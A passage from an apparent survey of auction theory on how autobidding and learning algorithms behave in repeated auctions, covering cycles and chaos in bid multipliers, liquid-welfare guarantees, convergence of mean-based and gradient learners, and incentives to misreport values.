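These cycles come from simulations, but Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that bids can repeat forever. They show that bidders can reproduce any bounded path of a linear dynamical system, in which each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables. Some of these paths repeat exactly, and others are quasi-periodic, meaning that they come close to repeating but never do so exactly.

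The construction uses items that one bidder always wins and for which another always sets the price. If an item is worth 2a to bidder i and a to bidder k, and both multipliers stay between 1.1 and 1.9, bidder i wins it and gains 2a − a·m_k. Raising m_k therefore pushes m_i down, with a strength a that can be chosen freely. Additional bidders whose multipliers stay at 2 set fixed prices, which provide the constant terms.

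One worked example has 6 bidders and 26 items. Bidder 1 wins an item priced by bidder 4, for a gain of 2 − m_4, and five items worth 1.9 each at a price of 2, for a loss of 0.5. Its total surplus is 1.5 − m_4. Likewise, the surpluses of bidders 2, 3 and 4 are 1.5 − m_1, 1.5 − m_2 and 1.5 − m_3. From starting multipliers of 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 1.5, the solution is

m_1 = 1.5 − 0.4 cos t and m_2 = 1.5 + 0.4 sin t,

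which is a circle that repeats about every 6.3 time units.

However, the starting point has to be exactly right. If bidders 1 and 3 start slightly too high and bidders 2 and 4 slightly too low, these errors grow more than 500-fold in each turn and the bids leave the circle. The theorem therefore proves that repeating paths exist, but not that bids from ordinary starting points reach them. The three-bidder ring is better evidence that they do, although that evidence comes from simulation.

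The same paper builds logic circuits out of bidders, with high and low multipliers standing for true and false. The stable equilibria of such a market correspond exactly to the consistent settings of its circuit, and some circuits have no consistent setting. For example, if X must be the opposite of Y, Y the opposite of Z, and Z the opposite of X, the market has no stable equilibrium, and its multipliers keep cycling in simulation.

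### Imitating a chaotic circuit

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially while the paths stay within bounds, so long-range prediction fails even though the system is deterministic. Chua's circuit is a simple chaotic electronic circuit. Its state consists of two voltages and a current, and its equations are linear except for one term that depends on a single voltage. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* represents each of these three quantities with a different bidder's multiplier, and chooses the other bidders and the items so that the three multipliers change at almost the same rates as the quantities in the circuit.

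Some quantities in the circuit push others up, but when a rival raises its bids in an auction, the price rises and the winner's surplus falls. The paper therefore gives each of the three bidders a mirror bidder, whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the original. When the original multiplier rises, the mirror's falls, so the mirror sets a lower price for a third bidder, whose surplus rises.

The mirror bidder wins an item worth 1.95λ to it and λ to the original bidder, so it pays λm, where m is the original multiplier. It also buys from a continuous range of items that are each worth 1 and have reserve prices from 1.05 upward. The paper chooses the number of items at each price so that, when the mirror's multiplier is m̄, its losses on them total λ(m̄ − 1.05). Its surplus is then

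1.95λ − λm − λ(m̄ − 1.05) = λ(3 − m − m̄).

If m̄ is below 3 − m, the mirror bidder has a surplus and raises its bids, and if m̄ is above 3 − m, it lowers them. A larger λ speeds up this correction, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log λ)/λ.

The nonlinear term also comes from items with reserve prices. As a bidder's multiplier rises past a reserve price p above 1, the bidder starts to buy the items at that price and loses p − 1 on each. With the right number of items at each price, the bidder's surplus can follow any decreasing curve. The circuit's curve does not always decrease, so the construction first subtracts a steep straight line from it and adds that line back to the linear part.

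The paper proves that a market can match the circuit's rates of change as closely as desired. But small errors in the rates can add up to large errors in the path, so this alone doesn't show that the market is chaotic. Zbigniew Galias gave a computer-assisted proof in 1997 that the circuit itself is chaotic. His proof tracks how two small regions of states evolve, using interval arithmetic to keep strict bounds on every rounding error.

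The evidence that the market is chaotic is numerical. With λ = 100, the estimated Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate, is about 0.142. At that rate, a small gap between two paths doubles about every five time units, and a gap of one part in 100 million grows to 0.1 in a little over 110 time units. The paper also reports that Galias's geometric condition held for a much larger λ, but the check did not use interval arithmetic. Together, these results are strong evidence of chaos but not a proof, which exists only for the original circuit.

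### Chaos from large steps

Real bidders adjust in steps, and large steps can produce chaos in far simpler markets. In the two-bidder market with values of 2 and 1, suppose each bidder scales its multiplier by e^(ηU_i) after every round, where η is the step size (or learning rate). If the two multipliers start equal, they stay equal, and each round changes their shared value from m to m·e^(η(2 − m)).

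When η is below 1, multipliers that start near 2 settle at 2. At η = 1.1, they can alternate between 1 and 3. A cycle of length three exists from about η = 1.61, and by a theorem of Li and Yorke (1975), the market then has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. But these starting points may be so rare that a random start would almost never hit one.

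This example is fragile in other ways too. It works only if the two bidders start out exactly equal, and the chaos disappears if they never let their multipliers fall below 1, which is a sensible rule because bidding less than an item's rescaled value only loses worthwhile items. Average revenue is also the same as in equilibrium, because the multiplier stays within bounds, so the surpluses must average to zero and the average price must be 2.

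A market with just one bidder and reserve prices gives a clearer case. All items are worth 1 per unit, and their reserve prices are spread evenly from zero upward. With a multiplier of m, the bidder wins m units, pays m²/2, and has a surplus of m − m²/2. The most it can win within its target is 2 units, at a multiplier of 2. If it adds η times its surplus to its multiplier after each round, then

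m(t+1) = m(t) + η(m(t) − m(t)²/2).

Setting r = 1 + η and x = (r − 1)m/(2r) turns this update into x(t+1) = r·x(t)(1 − x(t)), the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. The slope of the update at m = 2 is 1 − η, so the multiplier m settles at 2 if η is below 2. The table compares η = 1 with η = 3.

| Update | η = 1, start at 1 | η = 3, start at 1 | η = 3, start at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 2.500 | 2.501 |
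| 2 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 1.914 | 1.907 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.161 | 2.174 |
| 6 | 2.000 | 2.526 | 2.554 |
| 8 | 2.000 | 1.706 | 1.447 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 0.769 | 0.077 |

With η = 1, the multiplier reaches 2 within four updates. With η = 3, it never settles, and two runs that start 0.001 apart differ tenfold after ten updates.

When η = 3, the bidder still meets its target on average, but from typical starting points its multiplier averages 4/3, so it wins a third less than it could. Simulations in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* likewise show average revenue and welfare well below their equilibrium levels in the chaotic case.

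### How far these examples reach

Small enough steps prevent the chaos in the last two markets, and a bidder whose bids drop by three quarters in one update would presumably try smaller ones. The imitation of Chua's circuit doesn't depend on step size, but it needs items and reserve prices chosen to fit the circuit's equations. In all the constructions, the items and their values also either stay the same in every round or come from a fixed distribution.

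Neither paper measures how common such markets are. For bidders with budgets, own-spend dominance would rule out endless cycling. The examples show that no general convergence theorem can cover second-price auctions under these rules, but they don't show that bids on any real platform never settle.

Whether bids settle also depends on the payment rule. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated two linked rings of three bidders in which winners paid a weighted average of their own bid and the second-highest bid. The bids kept moving when the second-highest bid had a weight above about 0.85 and settled when it had less, so a small first-price component was enough to stop the cycling, at least in this market. In a pure first-price auction, all multipliers converge to 1 in any market with smooth spending, in line with the earlier convergence result for targets.

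### Good outcomes without convergence

The main reply to these examples is that a market can work reasonably well even if its bids never settle. Gaitonde and colleagues show, for example, that bidders with budgets secure at least half the maximum liquid welfare (value won, capped at each bidder's budget) when they all follow Balseiro and Gur's rule. Under that rule, a bidder bids v/(1 + μ) for an item worth v and raises μ after overspending.

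The proof follows each bidder through the series and compares what it wins with what it would win under the best possible allocation. If the value it wins reaches its total budget, its contribution to liquid welfare is already as large as it can be. Otherwise, the proof divides the auctions into two groups:

- When μ is zero, the bidder bids its full value. If it loses an item that the best allocation would give it, the winner pays at least that value, so the seller's revenue covers the loss.
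- When μ is positive, it rises and falls with the gap between spending and the per-auction budget. Over any stretch in which μ starts and ends near zero, these gaps cancel, so the bidder spends about its per-auction budget on average. The best allocation could not give it more liquid welfare than that per auction.

Summing over all bidders shows that the maximum liquid welfare is at most the liquid welfare achieved plus the seller's revenue, apart from an error term. Revenue can't exceed liquid welfare, because no bidder pays more than its budget or more than the value it wins. The maximum is therefore at most about twice what the bidders achieve, even if μ never settles.

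With n bidders, T auctions and a largest possible value of v̄, the error term is of order n·v̄·√(T log(v̄nT)). For ten bidders, a million auctions and values of at most 1, that is about 40,000, ignoring constants, compared with a total value for sale of at most a million. The theorem covers any core auction, including first-price and second-price auctions. In a core auction, no group of bidders could do better by striking a different deal with the seller. The 2025 version of the paper extends the result to several other gradient-based rules.

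Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues (2023), in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, extend this guarantee to bidders who also have return-on-spend targets. Each bidder tracks two numbers, one for its budget and one for its target:

μ_B(t+1) = μ_B(t) + η_B(p − ρ)

μ_R(t+1) = μ_R(t) + η_R(γp − vx)

In these updates, p is the payment, ρ is the per-auction budget, γ is the target, v is the item's value, x is the share of the item won, and η_B and η_R are step sizes. The bidder uses whichever number gives the lower bid, but updates both after every auction.

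Each number is a running account. The second starts at γ − 1, which gives a bid of v/γ, and no purchase at or below that price can violate the target. The bidder bids more only after building up a surplus. Suppose every item is worth 1, the target is 2, and the highest rival bid is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. A bid of 0.5 is always safe but wins only half the auctions. Each win at 0.25 adds to the surplus, which the bidder can later spend on wins at 0.75. With small enough steps, the rule satisfies both the budget and the target in every run, even against hostile rivals.

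For these bidders, liquid welfare is the value won divided by the target, again capped at the budget. The proof is similar to the one for budgets alone. When a bidder bids at least v/γ and loses, the winner's payment covers the loss. When the bidder bids less than v/γ, the budget number must determine its bid, because the target number never rises above γ − 1. Its spending then averages out to its per-auction budget.

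In Lucier and colleagues' simulations, the multipliers did not always settle during the runs, but the constraints held and liquid welfare was high compared with simpler rules. This is direct evidence that allocations can be good even when bids do not settle. But the theorem requires every bidder to use the same algorithm.

### Weaker assumptions about behavior

Fikioris and Tardos (2022), in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, assume only that each bidder in a series of first-price auctions earns at least 1/γ of what it would have earned with the best fixed multiplier, whatever its learning rule. Here γ now measures how well the bidder learns. Maximum liquid welfare is then at most a fixed multiple of what the bidders achieve. That multiple is about γ + 1/2, plus a term that shrinks as γ grows, and according to Gaitonde and colleagues it is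 about 2.4 when γ = 1.

Known learning methods don't come close to γ = 1 when rivals can behave in any way. Gaitonde and colleagues report that, if bidders' values are at most 1, the best available γ is the number of auctions divided by the budget. With a budget of 0.1 per auction, γ is 10, so the bidders might achieve less than a tenth of the maximum.

Fikioris and Tardos show that in second-price auctions, liquid welfare can be an arbitrarily small share of the maximum even when the assumption holds with γ = 1, although fixed multipliers could achieve that maximum. The guarantee for second-price auctions thus depends on how the payment-based rules adjust bids, not just on how well each bidder does.

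*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) studies first-price auctions in which bidders have return-on-spend targets. It analyzes coarse correlated equilibria, the outcomes that low-regret learning leads to in ordinary repeated games. In these equilibria, liquid welfare is at least half the maximum if all bidders maximize the value they win, and at least 46% if some maximize value minus payments.

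### What half the maximum can hide

Liquid welfare depends on who wins the items, not on what they pay, so a welfare guarantee does little to constrain prices. In the earlier example of a coarse equilibrium, two bidders both value an item at 1, so welfare is at its maximum whoever wins, but the average price is 0.26 instead of the market-clearing price of 1. Prices could also swing widely from one auction to the next without reducing welfare.

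An outcome can also pass the welfare test without clearing the market. In the two-bidder market with values of 2 and 1, one bidder can win both items, at prices of 1 and 2. Liquid welfare is then 3, or three quarters of the maximum of 4. But at those prices each bidder could buy both items and still meet its target, so demand is twice the supply. If each bidder's preferred item were worth a very large amount instead of 2, such an outcome would achieve only slightly more than half the maximum.

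The guarantee also doesn't mean that each bidder does as well as it could. Gaitonde and colleagues, like Lucier and colleagues, separately bound a single bidder's regret, and these bounds are most useful when rival bids come from a fixed distribution. In that case, regret under Lucier and colleagues' rule is of order T^(7/8) over T auctions, or about 178,000 for a million auctions, ignoring constants. When rivals keep changing their bids, both papers compare the bidder with a sequence of multipliers that would spend the right amount in each auction, which may be far from the most profitable sequence. Lucier and colleagues note that their regret bounds guarantee nothing meaningful when all bidders are learning at once, although regret per auction appeared to fall over time in their simulations of that case.

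### Guarantees for one bidder and for short periods

A total over the whole series could also hide long periods in which a bidder wins nothing. Fikioris and colleagues address both this problem and how individual bidders fare, in a simpler market where every win is equally valuable. Their bidder changes its bid by η(ρ − p) after each auction, the same rule that produced the harmless alternating bids in the earlier example. They scale money so that the per-auction budgets add up to 1, which makes ρ the bidder's share of the total budget.

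Suppose a bidder has a share ρ of the money, starts by bidding ρ, and uses a step size of 1/√T. It then wins at least ρT − 3√T of T auctions, however its rivals bid, even if they all work together, as long as they stay within their own budgets. For example, a bidder with a quarter of the money wins at least 2,200 of 10,000 auctions. This holds in both first-price and second-price auctions.

The rivals do best by always matching the bidder's bid and choosing who wins. If they take the item, the bidder pays nothing and raises its bid, so their next win costs more. If they let the bidder win, the bidder pays its full bid but lowers its next bid only in proportion to what it overspent. The proof shows that rivals can gain only about 3√T extra wins by making the bidder raise and lower its bid this way.

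When all bidders use the rule in first-price auctions, each bidder's wins are also spread evenly over time. With equal budgets, the bidders eventually take turns in a fixed order. For four bidders and a step size of 0.001, the theorem guarantees this after about 55,000 auctions. If budgets are unequal, then after an initial phase a bidder's wins in any period of up to about √T auctions fall short of its share by at most an amount that does not grow with T.

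The proof for unequal budgets explicitly requires a very small step size, at most about 0.0000015 if the bidder with the smallest budget has a quarter of the money. With a step size of 1/√T, where T is the number of auctions, meeting that limit takes at least about 470 billion auctions.

The wins are evenly spaced because bids converge: the proof first shows that all bids end up within a narrow band around the market-clearing price of 1. For second-price auctions, Fikioris and colleagues prove only the guarantee on total wins, so a bidder could still win its share in a few long bursts.

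## Learning without budgets

When bidders have no budgets and each auction sells one item, every price from the second-highest value to the highest clears the market. Suppose two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5. At any price between 0.5 and 1, only the first bidder wants it, so demand equals supply. Below 0.5 both want it, and above 1 neither does.

Bidders without budgets want to maximize value minus payment. In a first-price auction, this is harder to learn than keeping to a budget, even though the market can clear at a range of prices rather than a single price.

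Low regret doesn't guarantee a price in the range, as the earlier coarse correlated equilibrium with an average price of 0.26 showed. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives a simpler example with two bidders who both value the item at 1. They always bid the same amount as each other, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, so the price averages about 0.46. Low-regret bidders can reach this outcome if each follows a fixed schedule of these bids for as long as the other does, and switches to an ordinary learning rule if the other deviates. Such bidders behave more like a cartel than like learners, so the positive results need a narrower class of rules.

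### Rules that avoid bids with a poor record

Most of the results concern mean-based rules, which rarely use a bid that would have done clearly worse than another so far. Let α_t(b) be the average gain that bid b would have brought over the first t auctions. A rule is mean-based if there is a sequence γ_t that shrinks to zero such that, whenever

α_t(b′) − α_t(b) > γ_t for some other bid b′,

the bidder uses b in the next auction with probability at most γ_t. If γ_t is 0.05 and bids of 0.6 and 0.8 would have averaged gains of 0.3 and 0.2, the bidder has at most a 5% chance of bidding 0.8.

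Follow the Leader, which always picks the bid with the best average, is mean-based, as are a version that occasionally tries a random bid and multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes. Durmann and Kleber point out in *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) that regret measures how well a bidder has done, while the mean-based property restricts what it does next. Some mean-based rules also have low regret, but Follow the Leader is not guaranteed to.

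### Values that change from auction to auction

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies bidders whose values are redrawn at random for every auction. Values and bids lie on a grid from 1/H to 1, and each bidder keeps a separate record for each value it might have. In an initial phase, before using these records, all bidders bid at random regardless of their values.

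After that phase, mean-based bidders in second-price auctions bid their true values with high probability. The price is then the second-highest value, which is the lowest market-clearing price.

The random phase matters because second-price auctions have equilibria other than truthful bidding. If one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by changing. Against random bids, bidding one's true value does strictly better than any other bid, because underbidding sometimes misses a profitable item and overbidding sometimes wins an unprofitable one. Once rivals bid truthfully, their bids still look random because their values are random. The hard part of the proof is to show that truthful bidding stays ahead while bidders are still learning to bid truthfully.

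The theorem requires a very long random phase. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, its formula requires about 7.7 million random auctions to keep the permanent part of the failure probability at 1%. With three bidders, it requires about 1.7 billion. In experiments, Feng and colleagues found much faster convergence.

The first-price theorem covers only two bidders with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both learn to bid half their value, which is the standard equilibrium for this case. These bids don't always produce a market-clearing price. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the price is 0.4, and both bidders want the item at that price. This happens whenever the lower value is more than half the higher one, which is true in half of all auctions. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most. The lowest market-clearing price is the second-highest value, and the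 auction price matches it only on average, at 1/3.

The outcome is much less clear for other value distributions. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* cites a proof that, for non-concave distributions, bidders with low regret can still reach outcomes far from the competitive one, no matter how fine the bid grid is.

### Fixed values in first-price auctions

Sometimes the same few companies compete repeatedly for the same kind of ad slot, and their values hardly change. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, analyze this case without an initial random phase. Values and bids are whole numbers, everyone bids below their value, and a random draw breaks ties. The result depends on how many bidders share the highest value, here called v.

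| Bidders with the highest value | What mean-based bidders do |
|---|---|
| Three or more | All of them end up bidding v − 1, and the bidding probabilities themselves converge |
| Two | In almost all auctions, both bid v − 1 or both bid v − 2, but the probabilities may not converge |
| One | Bids may not approach a Nash equilibrium in either sense |

The proof eliminates low bids one at a time. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10. If both bid 0, each wins half the time and gains 5 on average, but a bidder who switched to 1 would win every time and gain 9. Both therefore learn to avoid 0. The same reasoning then eliminates 1, because 2 does better, and so on through 7.

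Two bidders who each value the item at 10 have a reason to outbid each other only until they reach 8. If both bid 8, each gains 2 half the time, for an average of 1, and a bid of 9 would also gain exactly 1. Neither bid has the better record, so the pair may settle on either. In the paper's experiments, the outcome varied between mean-based rules, and sometimes between runs of the same rule. With three such bidders, a tie at 8 gives each an average of only 2/3, so the bids move up to 9.

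When at least two bidders share the highest value, that value is the only market-clearing price. Prices in almost all auctions end up within two bid steps of it, or two cents if bids are in cents.

Deng and colleagues don't know how long this takes. In their proof, the number of auctions allowed for eliminating each successive bid grows by a factor of at least 8NV, where N is the number of bidders and V is the largest possible value. For three bidders who value the item at 10, the factor is 240, and it applies seven times. The actual process is surely faster, but Kolumbus and Nisan report that two equal bidders converged very slowly, perhaps more slowly than in any of their other simulations.

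The counterexample for a single top bidder has values of 10, 7 and 7. Everyone uses Follow the Leader with a particular tie-breaking rule, and the bids repeat every three auctions:

| Auction | Bidder 1 (value 10) | Bidder 2 (value 7) | Bidder 3 (value 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The third row isn't a Nash equilibrium, because bidder 1 could have won with a bid of 2. But a bid of 2 would win only one auction in three, for an average gain of 2.67, while a bid of 7 always wins, for a gain of 3. Bidders 2 and 3 gain nothing from any bid they are allowed to make, so their records give them no reason to prefer one bid to another.

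The bidders in this example do not reach a Nash equilibrium, but the market still clears, because the price in every auction is 7, which is within the market-clearing range of 7 to 10. The example does not show whether a single top bidder could push the price below that range.

Kolumbus and Nisan study two bidders who use low-regret, mean-based rules. They show that if the overall distribution of the bids converges over time, the higher-value bidder almost always wins and pays close to the second-highest value on average. They don't prove that the distribution converges, although it did in their simulations of multiplicative weights. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues extend this argument to first-price auctions with a reserve price and to bidders with different goals. They show that the item always sells in the equilibria that such learners can converge to.

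Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, removed the condition for a different rule, online gradient ascent. Each bidder keeps a probability for every possible bid. After each auction, it adds a small multiple (the step size) of each bid's expected gain to that bid's probability, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. If the two bidders with the highest values use this rule with suitable step sizes, the long-run average price is at least the second-highest value minus two bid increments. The other bidders can do anything except overbid. If the top two values are more than two increments apart, the average price converges to the second-highest value.

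This holds however many bidders share the top value, but it needed a new kind of proof. Online gradient ascent isn't mean-based, and in some games it keeps using a strategy even though another would do better whatever the other players do. Ahunbay and colleagues construct a function that would have to keep changing in one direction if the top bidder went on using a low bid. Since the function is bounded, the low bid's share of all bids must shrink toward zero. They then repeat the argument for the next bid up.

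### A runner-up with nothing to learn from

In second-price auctions with fixed values, the price can stay below the market-clearing range forever. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights bidders with values of 1 and 0.5, without an initial random phase. The higher-value bidder soon won every auction, at an average price of about 0.27.

The runner-up's bids set this price, and the runner-up stops learning too early. At first both bidders bid more or less at random. The first bidder quickly learns to stay above 0.5, where it always wins and every bid up to 1 does equally well. From then on, the runner-up gains zero from every possible bid, so its record of past gains stops changing. It keeps bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5, with somewhat more weight on higher bids because those won a few early auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens whenever the two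 bidders' values differ. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes the outcome as a degree of tacit collusion, though neither bidder is trying to help the other.

The bidders in Feng and colleagues' theorem avoid this problem because their values keep changing, so today's runner-up may well win tomorrow and has a reason to learn. Their long random phase also helps. Kolumbus and Nisan suggest that the revenue loss should be smaller in practice, where there are many advertisers with varying values, but they consider it far from clear that the loss is small.

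Low prices also give the owners of bidding software a reason to enter false values. Suppose one owner values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. If both enter their true values, the first always loses. If the first enters 1 instead, its software wins every auction at about 0.27, and the owner gains about 0.13 each time. The item now goes to the owner who values it less. Entering an even higher value lowers the price further, toward 0.25, because the software then almost never bids low enough for the rival's software to win and learn that higher bids earn more.

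This reverses the usual advice that truthful bidding is safe in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones. Kolumbus and Nisan find that owners who bid through software in a first-price auction can't gain in the long run by giving it a false value, because the price ends up at the second-highest value anyway. The result depends on the same unproved assumption that the bids settle.

It also fails when a first-price auction sells two ad slots. In one example, the top slot brings twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and both owners value a click at 1. The simulated bids rise and fall together without settling. When both owners enter their true values, the seller collects 31% of the total value. But each owner can do better by entering a false value. They end up with one exaggerating as much as possible and the other understating somewhat, which reduces the seller's share to 11%.

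### Several identical units

Treasury bonds, electricity and pollution permits are often sold in many identical units. In a pay-as-bid auction of M units, each bidder submits a separate bid for each unit it wants, the M highest bids win, and bidders pay what they bid for each unit they win. A first-price auction is the case M = 1. The market clears at any single price between the (M+1)th-highest and the Mth-highest of all bidders' values for each additional unit.

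The rules don't require winners to pay the same price, but Galgana and Golrezaei (2023) prove in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions* that in any pure Nash equilibrium (one without random bids), the winning bids differ by at most one bid step. A bidder who bid more than one step above the lowest winning bid could bid less and still win.

They also show that such an equilibrium exists near the market-clearing price if removing any one bidder leaves the Mth-highest value unchanged after rounding down to the bid grid. No bidder can then lower the price by holding back. With one unit, the condition means that the two highest values round down to the same number, which is similar to Deng and colleagues' case with two top bidders.

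Low regret doesn't guarantee a common price, since some coarse correlated equilibria have winning bids more than one step apart. In simulations, though, learning bidders came close to a common price. Galgana and Golrezaei ran 100,000 auctions in each of 50 random markets, with bidders using a version of multiplicative weights that learns a bid for each unit. They also simulated uniform-price auctions, where every winner pays the lowest winning bid. The table gives the median ratio of the highest to the lowest winning bid late in the runs with ten units.

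| Bidders | Bid levels | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1.16 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.09 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.06 | 1.28 |

The pay-as-bid ratios are about what a difference of one bid step would produce. In one example, however, a small change to the values broke the condition for an equilibrium near the clearing price, and some bidders' bids then cycled instead of settling.

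A common price also isn't necessarily a market-clearing price. All values in these markets were random draws between 0 and 1, so with three bidders and ten units the clearing range runs on average from about 0.65 to 0.68, but the reported revenue implies an average price of about 0.57. With five bidders, the range is 0.78 to 0.80 and the price is about 0.74. Part of the gap comes from the coarse bid grid and from early auctions in which bidders were still learning. But a bidder who wants a third of the units can also lower the price by bidding less, and this effect shrinks as the number of bidders grows.

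### Buyers who do not know how scarce the good is

The bidders discussed so far all face the same rivals repeatedly. On a site such as eBay, a buyer typically wants one item, faces different rivals in each auction and leaves after winning. The buyer may not know whether the good is scarce. Lauermann, Merzyn and Virág (2017), in *Learning and Price Discovery in a Search Market*, ask whether prices in such a market still reflect supply and demand.

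In their model, every buyer values the good at v and every seller can supply one unit at cost c. The good is either scarce or plentiful, depending on how many buyers enter the market in each period, and nobody knows which. Each period, every buyer goes to a randomly chosen seller, so some sellers get several buyers and others get none. Each seller runs a first-price auction with a secret reserve price. Losing buyers learn only that they lost. Traders who fail to trade either stay for the next period or drop out for good, with a small probability that represents the friction in the market.

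Buyers start low and raise their bids after each loss. A loss suggests that there are many rivals, so the good is probably scarce and waiting for a bargain is less promising. But winning suggests that few rivals turned up, so the buyer could perhaps have got the good for less elsewhere. Even buyers who think the good is probably scarce therefore hold back at first.

Real bidders show a similar pattern. Lauermann and colleagues cite Juda and Parkes's (2006) study of eBay auctions for one model of Dell monitor. Of 508 buyers who bid in several auctions and won exactly one monitor, 40% paid more than $10 above the closing price of another auction they had bid in. Bidders also raised their maximum bids by about 27 cents from one auction to the next.

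As the dropout probability approaches zero, outcomes become almost competitive. If more buyers than sellers enter when the good is scarce, some buyers must lose many times. They become nearly certain that the good is scarce and bid close to v, so nearly every seller eventually sells at about that price. If fewer buyers than sellers enter when the good is plentiful, a buyer often has no rival, and nearly every buyer eventually wins with a bid just above the reserve price.

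The exception is that when the good is plentiful, the price can stay above c instead of falling to c as it should. Suppose c is 0, v is 1 and every seller sets a reserve price of 0.3. No buyer bids less, because every seller would refuse, so no seller gains by accepting less. This persists only if sellers hold the strange belief that a bid of 0.29 would be a sign that the good is scarce, and so would hold out for more.

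Lauermann and colleagues rule this out by requiring that lower bids never make scarcity seem more likely. Bids just above 0.3 indicate that the good is plentiful, so a bid of 0.29 must too. If 80 buyers enter for every 100 sellers, a seller who insists on 0.3 sells only 80% of the time and earns about 0.24 on average, so the seller should accept 0.29. The same reasoning applies at any reserve price above c, and the price becomes fully competitive in the limit.

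Earlier work by Wolinsky (1990) and by Blouin and Serrano (2001) suggested the opposite. In their models, traders hold out longer for a good deal when they lose less by waiting, and prices can stay away from competitive levels even when frictions are small. Those traders can choose between only two prices. Here traders can adjust their prices gradually, and those who fail to trade offer better terms.

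Unlike the algorithms, these buyers learn a fact about the market rather than how to bid. Their strategy is the best response to everyone else's from the day they arrive. The theorem therefore describes equilibria in which the mix of beliefs in the population stays constant, and it doesn't explain how traders would find their equilibrium strategies.

### What each kind of bidder must know

| Bidder | Must know in advance | Must find out from the auctions |
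|---|---|---|
| Bidder with a budget, using the rule of Gao and colleagues | Its values and its per-auction budget | Whether it won |
| Mean-based bidder | Its value | What each other bid would have gained, or an estimate |
| Gradient-ascent bidder | Its value | What each bid would gain on average against its rivals' current bidding probabilities |
| Simulated pay-as-bid bidder | Its value for each unit | Its rivals' highest bids |
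| Buyer in the eBay-like market | Its value, how many traders enter in each case, and how everyone else bids | Whether it won |

The mean-based requirement depends on what the auction discloses. Google's exchange discloses the minimum winning bid to buyers, who can use it to work out what any other bid would have gained. A bidder with feedback only from its own auctions has to try different bids, including ones that seem bad. Durmann and Kleber prove that γ_t then can't shrink faster than 1/√t. Ignoring constants, this means that after 10,000 auctions the bidder can't reliably avoid a bid whose average gain is within 0.01 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

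In the theorem of Ahunbay and colleagues, gradient ascent uses the probabilities with which rivals choose their bids. Ordinary auctions don't disclose these probabilities, and even a full list of past bids would show only the bids that rivals made.

The buyers in the eBay-like market see as little as bidders with budgets do, but they can learn much more from each loss because they have a correct model of the market. A buyer with a wrong model would draw the wrong conclusions from its losses. For example, if its rivals were overbidding by mistake, it would think the good was scarcer than it was and raise its own bids too.

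## Whether a bidder gains by abandoning the learning rule

The convergence proofs for first-price auctions assume that every bidder follows the same rule, but a bidder may have reasons not to. It could bid differently, give its bidding software a false budget or target, or plan its bids around its rivals' learning.

### Paying less for the same items

In the earlier two-bidder market, A values the two items at 3 and 1, B values them at 1 and 2, and each has a budget of 0.5 per round. A pays 0.5 for item 1 but could win it for just over B's bid of 0.25.

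This saving lasts even if B keeps using PACE, the rule from Gao and colleagues. B's multiplier depends only on its budget and the value it wins, and B still wins every item 2 and loses every item 1, so its bids stay about the same.

If A values unspent money, its value minus payment rises from 2.5 to almost 2.75 per round. If A cares only about the value it wins, it has to spend the saving on item 2 to benefit, which would bring its total value to nearly 3.5 if B's bids stayed fixed.

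But B would then win less, so PACE would raise B's bids for both items. If A wins a share f of item 2, B's multiplier becomes 0.25/(1 − f), and A pays a total of (0.25 + 0.5f)/(1 − f), which uses up A's budget when f is a quarter.

| What A does | Price of item 1 | Price of item 2 | A's value | A's unspent money | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows PACE | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bids just above B for item 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
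| Also wins a quarter of item 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last row matches one of this market's three second-price equilibria. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) explains why. In its model, each item is negligible and bidders maximize value. A bidder's best response in a first-price auction is to match the highest rival bid on every item that offers enough value per dollar and to bid nothing on the rest. It pays what it would have paid by bidding with a single multiplier in a second-price auction. If everyone bids this way, first-price auctions can have the same outcomes as second-price auctions, including several equilibria in one market. The unique first-price equilibrium therefore depends on bidders paying more than they need to.

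A bidder who sees only its own results has to find out how low it can bid. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets*, give a method for a bidder who values unspent money. It uses past auctions to estimate G(b), the chance that a bid of b wins, and then chooses the bid that maximizes

(v − (1 + λ)b) · G(b).

Here v is the item's value and λ measures how scarce the bidder's money is. The number λ rises when estimated spending exceeds the per-auction budget. The chosen bid never exceeds v/(1 + λ), which is what a bidder with a single multiplier would bid.

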